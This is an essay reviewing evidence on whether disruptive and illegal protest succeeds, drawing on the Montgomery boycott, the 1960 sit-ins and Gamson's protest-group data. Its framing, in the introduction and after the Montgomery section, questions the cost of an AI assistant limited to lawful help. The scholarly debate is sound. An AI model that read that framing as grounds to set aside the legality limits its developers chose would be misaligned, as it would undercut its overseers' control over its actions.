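# Whether disruptive and illegal protest succeeds, and what an AI limited to lawful help would forgo

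## Disruptive, illegal and violent protest, and what counts as success

Protest is public, collective pressure on a government, company or society to change something. It ranges from petitions and marches through strikes, sit-ins and roadblocks to arson and riots. For about fifty years, social scientists have tried to establish whether movements that disrupt daily life, break the law or use violence win more than movements that do none of these.

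Whether disruptive and illegal protest succeeds matters to activists, to governments deciding how hard to police a roadblock and, more recently, to the developers of AI assistants. An assistant that helps only with lawful action will turn away some people organising for good causes. How much is lost as a result depends on how much moral change illegal protest has brought about that lawful protest could not have.

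The evidence is hard to interpret. Sit-ins and riots both break the law but have little else in common, so a study of riots is poor evidence about sit-ins. A movement can also get front-page coverage for a year without changing any policy, so whether it succeeded depends on how success is defined. And researchers can't observe how the same movement would have done without its sit-ins.

### Legality, disruption and violence

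Arguments about "radical" protest tend to run three properties together. Legality depends on the law in force where and when the protest happens, and lawful protest breaks none of it. Disruption is a matter of how a protest works: disruptive protest gets its force from interrupting business, traffic or government, whether or not the interruption is legal. Violence means attacks by the participants on people or, in many datasets, on property. The properties can come apart:

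| Example | Legal? | Disruptive? | Violent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March with a permit | Yes | Little | No |
| Lawful strike | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lunch-counter sit-in in the segregated American South | No | Yes | No |
| Riot | No | Yes | Yes |

Protest can also be illegal without being disruptive, as when people hold a silent vigil under a ban on public assembly. Researchers study this combination less. The table has no row for lawful violence because hardly any legal system allows it.

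Sit-ins are a form of nonviolent lawbreaking, meaning illegal protest that injures no one and destroys no property. When people do this in public to change a law or policy, it is usually called civil disobedience. Sabotage, the planned damage of property to stop an activity or raise its cost, is illegal and disruptive, but datasets differ on whether it counts as violent.

The table also shows that riots and permitted marches differ in all three properties, so comparing them settles little. If riots lose votes, the cause might be the lawbreaking, the disruption or the violence. We would have reason to expect a sit-in to have a different effect only if the cause was the violence.

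Most movements mix methods, which makes them harder to classify than single events. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all of them maximalist, meaning they aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. They classed each campaign as violent or nonviolent by its dominant method. Alexei Anisin, a critic of their work, wanted finer categories, including one for "unarmed violence" such as stone-throwing and Molotov cocktails. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, object that his dividing line is no clearer than Chenoweth and Stephan's. Anisin put Madagascar's campaign of 1991–93 in the unarmed-violence category, yet only 2 per cent of its 147 events in newswire reports included rock-throwing. Both coding rules are defensible, but the same campaign can count as nonviolent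 under one and violent under the other.

In mixed movements, one wing may also affect how well another does. A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest, and the radical flank effect is the change it causes, for better or worse, in the moderates' support or success.

### The Montgomery indictments

Looking up the statute is not always enough to establish whether a protest is legal, as the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, shows.

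On 1 December 1955 police in Montgomery arrested Rosa Parks, a black passenger who had refused to give up her seat on a segregated city bus. Four days later, according to the King Institute's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*, 90 per cent of the city's black residents stayed off the buses. That afternoon local ministers and other leaders formed the Montgomery Improvement Association (MIA) and elected Martin Luther King, Jr., a newcomer to the city, as its president. The boycott lasted over a year, supported by a car pool of about 300 cars.

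The boycott was disruptive. Black passengers made up at least 70 per cent of the bus company's riders, according to Randall Kennedy's legal history of the boycott, *Martin Luther King's Constitution* (1989), and the company cut its service and raised its fares. But staying off the buses was a very mild form of protest.

Alabama nonetheless had a law it could use against the boycott, a 1921 statute that made it a crime to conspire "without a just cause or legal excuse" to hinder a business. The legislature had passed it after a violent strike by Birmingham coal miners, according to SNAC, a database of archival records, and Kennedy places it in a package of measures against trade unions. On 21 February 1956 a grand jury indicted 115 leaders of the boycott under the statute, a number later reduced to 89, according to the King Institute's *Montgomery grand jury indicts 115 bus boycott leaders*.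 The indictment described Alabama as "committed to segregation by custom and by law", in a passage that Time's *The South City on Trial* printed that winter.

Only King stood trial. The prosecution called bus drivers who described bricks and gunfire hitting their buses, and black passengers who described threats, but none of them could connect the attacks to King or the MIA. The defence tried to show just cause by calling 35 witnesses, 31 of them bus passengers who described insults and worse from drivers. In his *Testimony in State of Alabama v. M. L. King, Jr.* (1956), King swore that he had "urged non-violence at all points" and had never urged anyone to stay off the buses. The prosecutor could contradict him on the second claim because the MIA's founding resolution asked every citizen to do so. *The Role of Law in the Civil Rights Movement* (1991) notes that the leaders preferred to speak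 of a "protest" rather than a "boycott" to keep clear of the statute's language.

The judge found King guilty, sentenced him to a $500 fine or 386 days in jail, and suspended the sentence. King's lawyers filed their appeal too late, so no higher court ruled on the conviction.

The boycott was illegal according to the court that convicted King in March 1956, but its legal status was otherwise less clear. In 1940 the US Supreme Court had struck down a companion statute against picketing, partly because the words "without just cause or legal excuse" had no ascertainable meaning. Three years later Alabama's supreme court upheld the boycott law anyway, ruling that "without just cause" meant "unlawful", which left unclear what the law forbade. The Harvard Crimson's *The Montgomery Mosey*, written during the boycott, observed that courts had upheld similar laws many times. In 1982 the US Supreme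 Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of a civil rights boycott in Mississippi, and Kennedy has little doubt that federal judges today would reverse King's conviction.

Enforcement was also one-sided. The White Citizens' Councils, which organised white resistance to desegregation, openly boycotted their opponents and were not prosecuted. The law on bus seating changed too. Parks broke state and city law by keeping her seat in December 1955. On 21 December 1956, the morning after a Supreme Court order reached the city, King legally sat near the front of a bus, in what had been the white section.

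So "illegal" in a study of protest means something like "the authorities of the day treated it as a crime". The label depends on the authorities as much as on the protesters, and limiting help to lawful action means accepting whatever the authorities have decided.

The violence around the Montgomery bus boycott would also make it hard to classify in a dataset. Someone shot at buses, so a rule that counts any violence around a campaign might label the boycott violent. But judged by its main method, it was among the most peaceful campaigns on record, and nearly all the violence, including the bombing of King's home, came from the boycott's opponents.

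The prosecution also did the city little good. Repression backfires when it loses the repressor more support than it gains, and Kennedy describes something very close to that. Defendants turned themselves in cheerfully. On the day of the arraignment, most black residents avoided motor transport out of respect. The trial put the boycott on the front page of the *New York Times* and on network television. A seventy-five-year-old woman had kept riding the buses throughout the boycott because she was old and sick, but *The Role of Law in the Civil Rights Movement* reports her remark that she would walk now that they had arrested her pastor. The county prosecutor had foreseen some of this. He thought small fines and short jail terms would not frighten anyone, and had wanted the bus company to seek an injunction instead.

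### Measures of success

Whether Montgomery was a success depends on the measure and on the date.

The most immediate measure of a protest's success is media attention, which researchers can count the next day. Soon after, polls can measure whether people support the cause or think it important. Votes and donations take a little longer to measure, but they carry more weight because they require people to give up time or money.

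The next two measures come from the sociologist William Gamson, whose 1975 study of American protest groups gave the field its standard definitions. A group wins *acceptance* when its opponents recognise it as a legitimate voice for the people it claims to represent. It wins *new advantages* when those people gain something they wanted. A group can win one without the other, as when a government consults it for years but concedes nothing, or grants its demand but refuses to meet with it.

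Enforced policy is further out, since a law can grant a right that nobody can safely use. Long-run cultural change is furthest out, and means a change in what people regard as normal or intolerable a generation later.

Most research has studied outcomes in the middle of this range. Giugni's (1998) review of the field, *Was It Worth the Effort?*, found that most studies dealt with political and policy outcomes and few with broader ones. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) criticize the nearly exclusive focus on whether laws pass, and they add an earlier stage, whether the US Congress takes up a subject at all. Congress has to discuss a bill before passing it, though discussion does not guarantee passage.

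Near measures are useful because other events have had little time to interfere. If media coverage jumps the day after a roadblock, the roadblock probably caused it. Their weakness is that attention may have no further effect, or an unwelcome one. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* stresses that movements can produce results contrary to their demands. It also cites research on American poor people's movements, which sometimes won more from the state than they had sought but more often won less. Judging movements by whether they achieved their stated aims misses these differences in outcome.

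How successful the Montgomery boycott looks depends on the date at which it is judged. By the end of March 1956 it had drawn wide attention, and reporters from England, France and India attended the trial. Money was coming in, and activists had founded a group called In Friendship to raise more in the North. At the trial the prosecutor put the MIA's spending on the boycott at some $30,000, a figure King would not confirm. The organisers had won only partial acceptance, since a group of white businessmen, the Men of Montgomery, negotiated with them directly but the city commission would not settle. They had gained few new advantages. King testified that there had been "some concession" on courtesy from the drivers and that everything else had been rejected outright. Votes are not a useful measure of the boycott's success, because Alabama kept most of its black citizens off the electoral rolls.

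On the morning of 13 November 1956 the boycott looked close to defeat. The city was in court asking for an injunction against the car pool, arguing that it had no licence, and the judge was about to grant it. Kennedy doubts that the boycott could have lasted much longer without the cars. That same day the US Supreme Court affirmed a ruling in *Browder v. Gayle* that bus segregation was unconstitutional.

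By Christmas, therefore, black Montgomerians had gained more on seating than they had asked for. The MIA had originally demanded courteous drivers, black drivers on mainly black routes, and first-come, first-served seating in which black passengers would still fill the bus from the back and white passengers from the front. "We are not asking an end to segregation," King had told a local paper in the boycott's first week. The ruling ended segregated seating but did not settle the demand for black drivers.

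The outcome in Montgomery looks worse again if it is judged in the spring of 1957. Snipers had fired on buses and hit a pregnant woman in both legs. Bombs had destroyed churches, and the city had suspended its bus service for several weeks. When the service resumed, many black riders avoided the front seats, some from fear and some from habit. In March the commissioners passed an ordinance that made it unlawful for black and white people to play cards, dominoes or baseball together. Elsewhere the results were mixed. Twenty-one southern cities had ended compulsory bus segregation without a court order by early 1957, but Miami, New Orleans and Atlanta kept it until further lawsuits between 1957 and 1959. Tallahassee replaced its segregation ordinance with one that made it a crime to take any seat other than the one the driver assigned, and drivers used it to keep the buses segregated.

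Judged over decades, the Montgomery boycott again looks like a success, because it became a model for later campaigns. Kennedy thinks the civil rights movement's most consequential achievement was a change in the consciousness of millions of people, especially black southerners, and that Montgomery helped begin it. He may well be right, though this claim would be the hardest to test.

### What would have happened anyway

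Even when a protest campaign clearly wins, the cause can be disputed. In the traditional account, the boycott desegregated Montgomery's buses, but Kennedy calls the successful litigation "the decisive action" and notes that the boycott by itself won no substantial concession from the city's politicians. *Social Movements and Social-Change Litigation* (2005) argues that the boycott and the lawsuit shaped and strengthened each other and that neither would have brought the change alone.

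Choosing between these accounts requires knowing what would have happened in Montgomery without the boycott. This unobserved alternative is called the *counterfactual*, and a tactic's effect is the difference between it and what actually happened. For Montgomery, one can at least guess. A federal appeals court had already ruled against South Carolina's bus segregation in 1955, and the Supreme Court had extended its 1954 ruling on segregated schools to beaches and golf courses, so bus segregation in Alabama probably would not have lasted much longer. It is less clear whether anyone would have sued in Montgomery in February 1956, or whether a court order alone would have meant as much to the people riding the buses. Montgomery is also an awkward case for judging what unlawful protest adds, because the lawsuit was lawful and the boycott was, in Alabama's view, a crime.

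Researchers cannot observe how a movement would have fared with different tactics, so they compare different movements. This creates a *selection problem*, because movements choose their tactics partly by their prospects. In an invented example, 100 movements have broad public support and 100 have narrow support. Whatever tactics they use, 60 per cent of the broad movements win and 20 per cent of the narrow ones do. Eighty of the broad movements choose nonviolence because they can fill the streets, and 80 of the narrow ones take up arms because they cannot. The nonviolent group then has 80 broad and 20 narrow movements and wins 48 + 4 = 52 times out of 100. The violent group has 20 broad and 80 narrow movements and wins 12 + 16 = 28 times. Nonviolence looks nearly twice as effective as violence, even though tactics have no effect on the outcome in this example.

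In applying this objection to real data, Onken and colleagues draw on work by Dahl and others, who argue that campaigns able to attract mass participation are more likely to choose nonviolence. That tendency could explain some of the gap reported by Chenoweth and Stephan, who found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded twice as often as violent ones, but how much it explains is an empirical question.

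The bias can also make violence look more effective than it is. Large movements win more often, and they are also more likely to include someone who throws a stone and to have a reporter nearby when it happens. Violence will then be correlated with success even if it didn't help. Gamson reached a similar view of his own sample, writing in 1989 that "violence is more a symptom of success than a cause".

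The most common remedy is *statistical control*, which means comparing movements that are alike in other respects. In the invented example, this removes the false effect, because broad movements win 60 per cent of the time with either tactic and narrow ones win 20 per cent. But a control can remove only differences that somebody measured, and the example records each movement's breadth of support. Researchers studying real movements have rough counts of participants, and often no data on morale, the organisers' skill or how close the opponent already was to giving in.

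Another approach uses chance variation in protest, and the standard source is the weather. Rain keeps some people at home, and where it falls doesn't depend on how sympathetic a town is to the cause. Suppose that marches on the same day drew an average of 1,000 people in towns that stayed dry and 600 in otherwise similar towns where it rained, and that support for the cause was later 2 percentage points higher in the dry towns. Dividing the 2 points by the 400 extra marchers gives an estimated effect of half a point per hundred marchers. Rain is used here as an *instrumental variable*, an outside influence on protest that lets a researcher separate the effects of protest from its causes.

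The method assumes that rain changed opinion only through its effect on the march, which no one can fully check. If rain also kept counter-protesters or television crews indoors, the half-point estimate combines their effect with the marchers'. The estimate also covers only protesters whom rain would deter, and they are unlikely to be the people who chain themselves to things in protest.

*Random assignment* avoids the selection problem. An experimenter randomly chooses who reads about a peaceful march and who reads about a roadblock, so any other differences between the groups, measured or not, are due to chance. But experimenters cannot assign riots to cities, so most such experiments give people a description or a video of a protest and ask for their views a few minutes later. The cleanest designs therefore measure outcomes at the near end of the scale, such as opinions and small donations.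 To study enforced laws and changed habits, researchers depend mostly on case histories and coded samples of movements, where the selection problem is worst.

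## Historical case studies of disruption as leverage

The best-known case histories of disruptive protest are in *Poor People's Movements*, a 1977 book by the political scientist Frances Fox Piven and the sociologist Richard Cloward. According to *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critical 1980 essay in *Dissent*, the book's lesson is that the American poor win what they win "by mass defiance, not by the use of the regular political system". Piven and Cloward also told organisers that much of their work was counterproductive, which helps explain why people still argue about the book.

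### The argument of *Poor People's Movements*

Poor people have little money to give to politicians and vote less than others, so politicians can usually ignore them. But institutions depend on their cooperation. Landlords need tenants to pay rent, factories need workers to turn up, and relief offices need applicants to wait quietly. When large numbers of people stop cooperating at once, it hurts someone more powerful.

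Piven and Cloward thought disruption alone was not enough, because a secure government can send in the police. In their account, disruption wins concessions when economic collapse or mass migration has already weakened voters' loyalties and the governing party can't count on its majority. Leaders then "must either promulgate concessions or institute repression", Piven and Cloward write in a line quoted in Waging Nonviolence's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over* (2022). Repression is the riskier choice when some of the leaders' own voters sympathise with the protesters.

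Organisers usually respond to an uprising by building a permanent organisation with members, dues and officers. Piven and Cloward thought this weakened the disruption that had won the concessions, because organisers spend their time recruiting and leaders who can get a meeting with a minister have something to lose. Officials court the organisation during unrest and lose interest once the unrest fades. In Gamson's terms, the group gets acceptance but its members stop getting new advantages.

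The book applies this argument to four movements:

- **Unemployed workers.** In the early 1930s crowds of jobless people, often with Communist organisers among them, blocked evictions and occupied relief offices. City budgets gave way, mayors appealed to Washington, and federal relief began in 1933. Local groups then merged into a national body, the Workers' Alliance, which lobbied officials while protest dwindled and the government cut relief.
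- **Industrial workers.** Strikers in 1934, and the workers who occupied car plants in 1936 and 1937, forced employers to deal with unions. Piven and Cloward stress that much of the unrest came before the big industrial unions, which later signed no-strike agreements and disciplined members who walked out.
- **Civil rights.** Black southerners' defiance and the white violence that met it split the Democratic Party between its southern white voters and its growing black electorate in northern cities. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and many activists moved into electoral politics.
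- **Welfare rights.** In the 1960s far more poor families claimed welfare, and officials granted far more of the claims. The National Welfare Rights Organization (NWRO) recruited members by helping them get special grants, and shrank after states abolished the grants.

Piven and Cloward took part in the last of these. In 1966 they proposed enrolling every eligible family on welfare, so that the strain on local budgets would force the federal government to guarantee a minimum income. They also disagreed with the NWRO's leaders about whether to build a membership organisation. Their book appeared after the NWRO had dissolved (Phenomenal World, 2020). They knew the organisation from the inside, but they also had a stake in their disagreement with its leaders.

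The four movements differed in how much they broke the law. Workers who occupied a factory were trespassing, and in 1939 the US Supreme Court ruled that employers could fire them for it. Families who claimed welfare they were entitled to broke no law, yet Piven and Cloward expected their claims to be disruptive too.

In her later work, Piven calls this leverage *interdependent power*, the power people have because others rely on what they do. In an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, she gave the example of domestic workers who refuse to work. Their refusal is in effect a strike, "sand in the gears of a system of exchanges", and the system may keep running, but badly. Her book *Challenging Authority* follows disruptive movements in American history from the revolutionary period onwards.

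A domestic worker who stays home from work usually breaks no law. Piven puts rule-breaking near the centre of her account, and Democracy Uprising's *Can Frances Fox Piven’s Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?* quotes her on people who "defy the rules that ordinarily govern their lives", but many of those rules are customs or an employer's orders rather than laws. If she is right, people need to break the law only where it forbids them to withhold what their opponents depend on, as Alabama's boycott statute did.

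### Objections and replies

Critics first challenged the claim about organisation. Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler argued in 1984 that organisations often make disruption possible. Aldon Morris, a sociologist of the civil rights movement, traced the sit-ins of 1960 to existing networks of black churches, colleges and civil rights groups. The Montgomery bus boycott supports their argument, since it depended on the Montgomery Improvement Association's car pool.

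Piven and Cloward replied that they had never opposed all organisation. They objected to large, permanent membership bodies and favoured small cadres of organisers who would spread defiance while it lasted. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, but the MIA is still an awkward case because it was a formal organisation that spent its money on keeping the disruption going. The critique in Dissent accepts that the Workers' Alliance was more rigid than the local groups that formed it, but attributes this rigidity to the Alliance's internal democracy and its switch from local to national targets.

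Another problem is that Piven and Cloward chose four movements that all grew large and won something. A reader learns little about crowds that disrupted a city and got nothing, or about poor people who gained from a quiet change in the law. Piven and Cloward replied that they had never promised victory, and that protesters win, at most, what circumstances have already made it possible to concede. That answers the charge of overclaiming but makes the selection problem worse, because a concession that was already possible might have come without the protest.

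The concessions may also have had other causes. Federal relief came in the worst depression in American history, under a new president with a large majority. According to Dissent's critique, some of the welfare increases that Piven and Cloward credit to protest came when there was apparently much less of it. Piven and Cloward also treat the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted unions, as a serious defeat for labour, but according to the critique, they ignore the 1946–47 strike wave that provoked it, the largest the country had seen.

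They argue that disruption works through elections, so the two are not rival explanations of change. Movements create conflicts that politicise voters, and politicians then have to respond. Piven accepts that this damages relations between movements and politicians. She told Waging Nonviolence that elected politicians depend on coalitions and find it hard to treat people who strain those coalitions as allies. The account is plausible but hard to test, because one can always say afterwards that leaders who conceded were electorally vulnerable and leaders who sent in troops were not. The argument needs a way to predict which opponents will give in.

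### Luders's two costs

The political scientist Joseph Luders supplied one by looking at the targets of protest. A target faces *disruption costs*, the losses a movement causes it, and *concession costs*, the losses it expects if it gives the movement what it wants. Piven and Cloward had concentrated on the first. Luders argued that the relative size of the two predicts the response, and Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out his four combinations:

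| | Conceding costs little | Conceding costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Protest costs little** | Follows local custom | Resists |
| **Protest costs a lot** | Concedes | Wavers between token concessions, talks and repression |

Suppose students sit in at the lunch counter of a downtown dime store, and black shoppers stay away in support. The figures here are invented. The owner loses $3,000 a month in profit and expects the protest to last six more months, so holding out would cost him $18,000. If he serves black customers, he expects to lose white customers worth $1,000 a month over the same period, or $6,000. Conceding would therefore save him $12,000, regardless of his views on segregation.

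A supper club on the edge of town, by contrast, has no black customers to lose, and its members pay partly because it excludes black people. A sit-in costs the owner perhaps $2,000 over six months, while admitting black diners would drive away business worth $40,000. The sit-in would have to cost him more than twenty times as much before he gained by giving in.

Other people can change these sums. If segregationists threaten to boycott any store that gives in, conceding might cost the dime store $24,000 instead of $6,000, and the owner will stall. If every store on the street desegregates on the same day, white shoppers have nowhere else to go, and the cost might fall to $1,000.

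Real merchants seem to have reasoned this way. In Austin, managers of two national chains refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores did too, and in Nashville six stores desegregated their lunch counters at the same time, without publicity. Young goes further in *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, arguing that the civil rights movement won because it directly hurt white business owners.

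Luders (2010) used the same reasoning in *The Calculus of Compromise* to explain how the movement could win against hostile white opinion. Most white southerners preferred segregation, but few of them gained much from segregated lunch counters or schools, so they would lose little by conceding. The Citizens' Councils and the Ku Klux Klan called for mass resistance, but in most places few people turned out.

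There is also a risk of circularity here, because a researcher who sees a shop give in can always decide that its concession costs must have been low. Luders guarded against this by reading internal documents and interviews and, in *Local Struggles* (2010), by choosing case studies in which the targets faced costs of different sizes.

Ideology is harder for Luders to explain, because he holds that targets act on costs and not on belief or emotion. Turner and De Fazio tried his model on Northern Ireland, where Catholics in 1968 were demanding fair access to public housing and an equal vote in local elections. On 5 October civil rights marchers in Derry defied a government ban, and an Irish television crew filmed police charging them with batons. The following month the Unionist government offered a reform plan that left out universal suffrage in local elections, much as Luders would expect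 from a target facing high costs whether it conceded or resisted. But William Craig, the minister who had banned the march, opposed the movement until he lost his post over it, and for years afterwards. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model should also count emotional and ideological costs. That seems right, though the model rules out fewer outcomes as researchers add more kinds of cost.

### Sit-ins and lunch counters in 334 cities

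The strongest statistical test of disruption as leverage is *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015), which compares every sizeable city in the U.S. South.

On 1 February 1960 four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. By mid-April students had launched sit-ins in more than 60 cities. The students broke the law nonviolently by occupying seats, and police in many places arrested them for trespass or breach of the peace. Lunch counters were segregated mostly by custom rather than by ordinance, so the laws the students broke were often ordinary ones that nobody would think unjust in themselves. Any violence came mainly from white bystanders.

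The sample covers 334 cities in 14 states, each with at least 10,000 people and 1,000 non-white residents. Biggs and Andrews recorded whether each city had a sit-in between 1 February and 14 April 1960, and 66 did. No southern city had desegregated its lunch counters in response by then, so the protests came before the outcome. They measured the outcome using lists kept by the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group, which showed that 90 of the cities had at least one desegregated lunch counter by the end of 1961. A separate list by the Southern Regional Council, an organisation that promoted interracial cooperation, matched CORE's for 92 per cent of the cities.

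By the end of 1961, 41 of the 66 cities with early sit-ins (62 per cent) had desegregated a lunch counter, compared with 49 of the other 268 cities (18 per cent). But this is a raw comparison, and there is good evidence that students sat in where segregation was already weak. Sit-ins were more likely where fewer people voted for strict segregationists, and far less likely in the most oppressive states.

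Biggs and Andrews therefore controlled for more than 20 characteristics, including membership in the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the segregationist vote, white supremacist organisations, past racial violence, black incomes and occupations, and the number of black college students. With these held constant, a sit-in made a city's odds of desegregating 5.0 times as high by the end of 1960 and 4.8 times as high by the end of 1961. With the Southern Regional Council's list, the figure was 6.9.

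A fivefold increase in the odds of desegregation is a smaller increase in its probability. A city with a 10 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 9, and five times that is 5 to 9, or a 36 per cent chance. A city that started at 50 per cent would rise to 83 per cent. The standard error of the 1960 estimate implies a 95 per cent range from about 1.5 to 16, so we can be much surer that sit-ins helped than of how much they helped.

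The result holds up well when Biggs and Andrews vary the analysis. It barely changes when they compare cities only with others in the same state, which removes differences between states, and it survives leaving out any single city. It is weakest when they drop the share of black workers in skilled and semi-skilled manual jobs. The multiplier for 1960 then falls below 3 and just misses conventional statistical significance. This is a minor concern because they can't explain why that share should matter.

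Sit-ins also seem to have helped desegregate nearby cities that had none. Orlando and Fredericksburg desegregated with little protest of their own but with protest in neighbouring cities, while Little Rock and Tallahassee, which had plenty of protest but were far from other centres of the movement, did not. In the main analysis, sit-ins elsewhere raised a city's odds of desegregating, and closer sit-ins raised them more. The evidence for this is weaker than for the local effect, because the pattern disappears in comparisons within states. There is better evidence that merchants followed other merchants. In late summer 1960, a city close to others that had already desegregated was about four times as likely to follow in a given period as a typical, more distant city. This effect had disappeared by the summer of 1961. If sit-ins did help neighbouring cities, comparing cities that had sit-ins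 with cities that didn't understates their total effect.

The results fit Luders's account fairly well. A white supremacist organisation in the county cut the odds of desegregation by five-sixths, as one would expect if merchants feared retaliation. Cities with more black purchasing power were more likely to desegregate. But ties to large national corporations made no difference, which he would not have predicted.

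The results on organisation partly support Piven and Cloward. Ordinary NAACP membership had no effect on whether a city had sit-ins, whereas CORE chapters and NAACP college chapters, which were closer to cadres, made sit-ins more likely. But NAACP membership did help protest lead to desegregation. A city with 354 members had almost four times the odds of desegregating by the end of 1960 as the same city would have had with 22. The sit-ins also did not give way to building membership organisations. According to *The Wave of Sit-In Protests in the American South, 1960*, cities with sit-ins recruited no more members afterwards than comparable cities without them.

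It is less certain how far the result extends beyond lunch counters. Most studies of disruptive protest have found no direct effect on policy, which Biggs and Andrews attribute partly to researchers adding up protest over whole states or countries. Their own case was also unusually favourable, because the students faced shopkeepers rather than legislators, the shops already relied on black customers, and the protest spread across the region within weeks. Even so, by the end of 1961, none of the cities studied in four Deep South states had a desegregated lunch counter. The outcome measure is also generous, since a city counted as desegregated if it had just one desegregated counter.

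The controls also don't account for how close each city's merchants were to giving in before the students arrived, so some of the apparent effect may still come from students choosing promising cities.

The main difficulty in judging what lawbreaking added is that sit-ins rarely happened alone. Students and their supporters also picketed, marched and boycotted stores, much of it legally. The data from the 334 cities show what happened when a campaign included sit-ins, but not how many lunch counters a boycott alone would have desegregated.

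## Gamson's sample of American protest groups and its reanalyses

Piven and Cloward picked four movements that had all grown large and won something. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975, enlarged 1990), William Gamson tried to avoid this selection bias by sampling groups that failed as well as groups that succeeded.

Gamson was arguing against the pluralist view of American politics, which held that the system was open to any group with a serious grievance and that moderation worked better than disruption. If that view were right, groups that used only polite methods should have done best.

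### Fifty-three groups and four outcomes

Abigail Fuller writes in a survey of research on nonviolent action that Gamson chose 53 groups at random from the hundreds that existed in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Random selection matters because a list made from memory would leave out most groups that neither won nor failed spectacularly.

Gamson took his information from published histories and used primary sources only as a last resort. This let him cover a century and a half, but it made his data dependent on what historians had thought worth recording. He also admitted that, to look for patterns across the groups, he had "ripped each from its historical context."

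Combining his two measures of success, acceptance and new advantages, gives four possible outcomes:

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Preemption | Collapse |

Fuller reports that 49 per cent of the groups won most or all of the new advantages they sought, which is 26 of the 53. Full response and preemption together therefore account for 26 groups, and co-optation and collapse for the other 27. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, notes that Gamson made little use of these four outcomes and mostly analysed the two measures separately.

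Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Groups that offered selective incentives (benefits that only members receive, such as strike pay) also did better. Successful groups tended to be bureaucratic, centralised and free of factions, which is some evidence against Piven and Cloward's view that building an organisation weakens a movement.

The book became famous for its finding that groups that used violence or other disruptive methods were more likely to win acceptance and new advantages, while groups that others attacked were less likely to. Gamson's wider category of "constraints" covered ways of making an opponent worse off, so it included strikes and boycotts as well as violence.

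### How few groups carry the violence finding

Gamson set out the violence result more carefully in *Three Perspectives on Three Books*, by Williams, Gamson and Tilly (1981). Fewer than 30 per cent of the groups had any violent encounter. Some of these were attacked by the authorities or hostile third parties and could not or did not fight back. Others fought, though it was not always clear who had started it. The groups that fought succeeded slightly more often than average, while all those that did not fight back failed.

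Thirty per cent of 53 is just under 16, so at most 15 groups had any violence in their history. At least two of those must have been passive victims, so at most 13 fought. If 13 fought, recoding the outcome of one group would change the fighters' success rate by about 8 percentage points, and recoding two would change it by about 15. If only eight fought, the changes would be 12.5 and 25 points.

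Chance could also produce a large gap. If 13 groups each had an even chance of winning, there would be about a nine in ten chance that between four and nine of them would win, a success rate of 31 to 69 per cent.

The average is also a low benchmark for the fighters, because it includes the passive victims, who all failed. If five groups were passive victims, the other 48 had all 26 successes, a rate of 54 per cent. The fighters would have to beat that rate to show any advantage over groups with no violence in their history.

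The success rate can also depend on how coders separate groups that fought from groups that were only attacked. In an invented example, eight groups fought and five of them won, or 62 per cent. Two more groups were crushed, and the coder counted them as passive because the histories describe them as victims. If their members threw a few stones back, both groups belong with the fighters, and the rate falls to 50 per cent. Historians may well be more likely to describe a group as a victim if it lost, which would make fighting back look more successful than it was.

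Luck is a less likely explanation for the failure of all the passive groups. If there were six, each with an even chance of success, all six would fail only once in 64 times. But that doesn't show that the attacks caused the failures, since opponents may prefer to attack groups that are already weak.

### Gamson's own reading

Gamson asked in the book whether he was ready to conclude that violence works, and answered "Not quite". He said small numbers were not the only reason for his caution. Violence was a central strategy for no more than one or two of the groups. He also thought the data counted against the common idea that violence comes from frustration, desperation and weakness. In his view, it came from impatience in groups that were confident and growing more effective.

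If he is right, a group may already be winning when it becomes impatient and gets into fights. A researcher would then count the group as both violent and successful, though it might have won without the fights.

Gamson also described violence as instrumental, something groups use "when they have some reason to think it will help their cause". Most of those who cited him took up only this part of his argument, though groups can be wrong to expect violence to help. John Williams, then working on a course Gamson taught, collected abstracts of more than a hundred articles and reviews that cited Gamson's book or two related ones. One 1975 review took Gamson's research to show that groups using violence achieve the most notable successes. In the working paper in which Gamson complained about this simplification, Williams himself wrote that violence is "frequently an effective method of achieving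 goals".

### What the reanalyses changed

Gamson printed his full dataset in the book, so critics could reanalyze it. They most often complained that he had compared success with one characteristic at a time. A table comparing violence with success can't show whether violent groups succeeded because they used violence or because, for example, they had more limited aims.

Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, analyzed several group characteristics together, using multiple regression and other methods. The strongest predictor was whether a group wanted to replace or destroy an established group, and groups with these displacement goals usually failed. The next strongest predictors were, in order, the number of alliances, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions. Violence did "not greatly aid the prediction" of how a group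 fared. Steedly and Foley attributed this to the unpredictable way established groups react to violence.

In his 1998 review, Giugni nonetheless lists Steedly and Foley among those who confirm Gamson's finding on violence, but their abstract doesn't support that. The most likely explanation is that willingness to use sanctions did help somewhat, and that readers have treated sanctions and violence as the same thing, even though a sanction such as a strike need not involve violence.

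Their model explained most of the variation in success between the groups, but with only 53 cases and many possible predictors, a model can fit well partly by chance.

Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis was the most damaging to Gamson. He found that neither organisation nor tactics had any effect on success. Part of his case rested on a stochastic model, which treats success as an event with some chance of happening at any given time. If tactics mattered, groups with better tactics should tend to win sooner. Giugni reports that the timing of success in this model was independent of both tactics and organisation. Goldstone proposed that broad national crises explained success better.

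A crisis could easily create a false link between violence and success. If a depression makes protesters angrier and the government more willing to spend money on them, violence and concessions will come in the same years, even if the violence gained nothing. Gamson himself found that political crises seemed to affect outcomes, although it made little difference whether a group was active in quiet or turbulent times.

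But small numbers are a problem for Goldstone too. A sample with at most 13 groups that fought could easily miss a real effect of fighting, so finding no effect is weak evidence that there is none.

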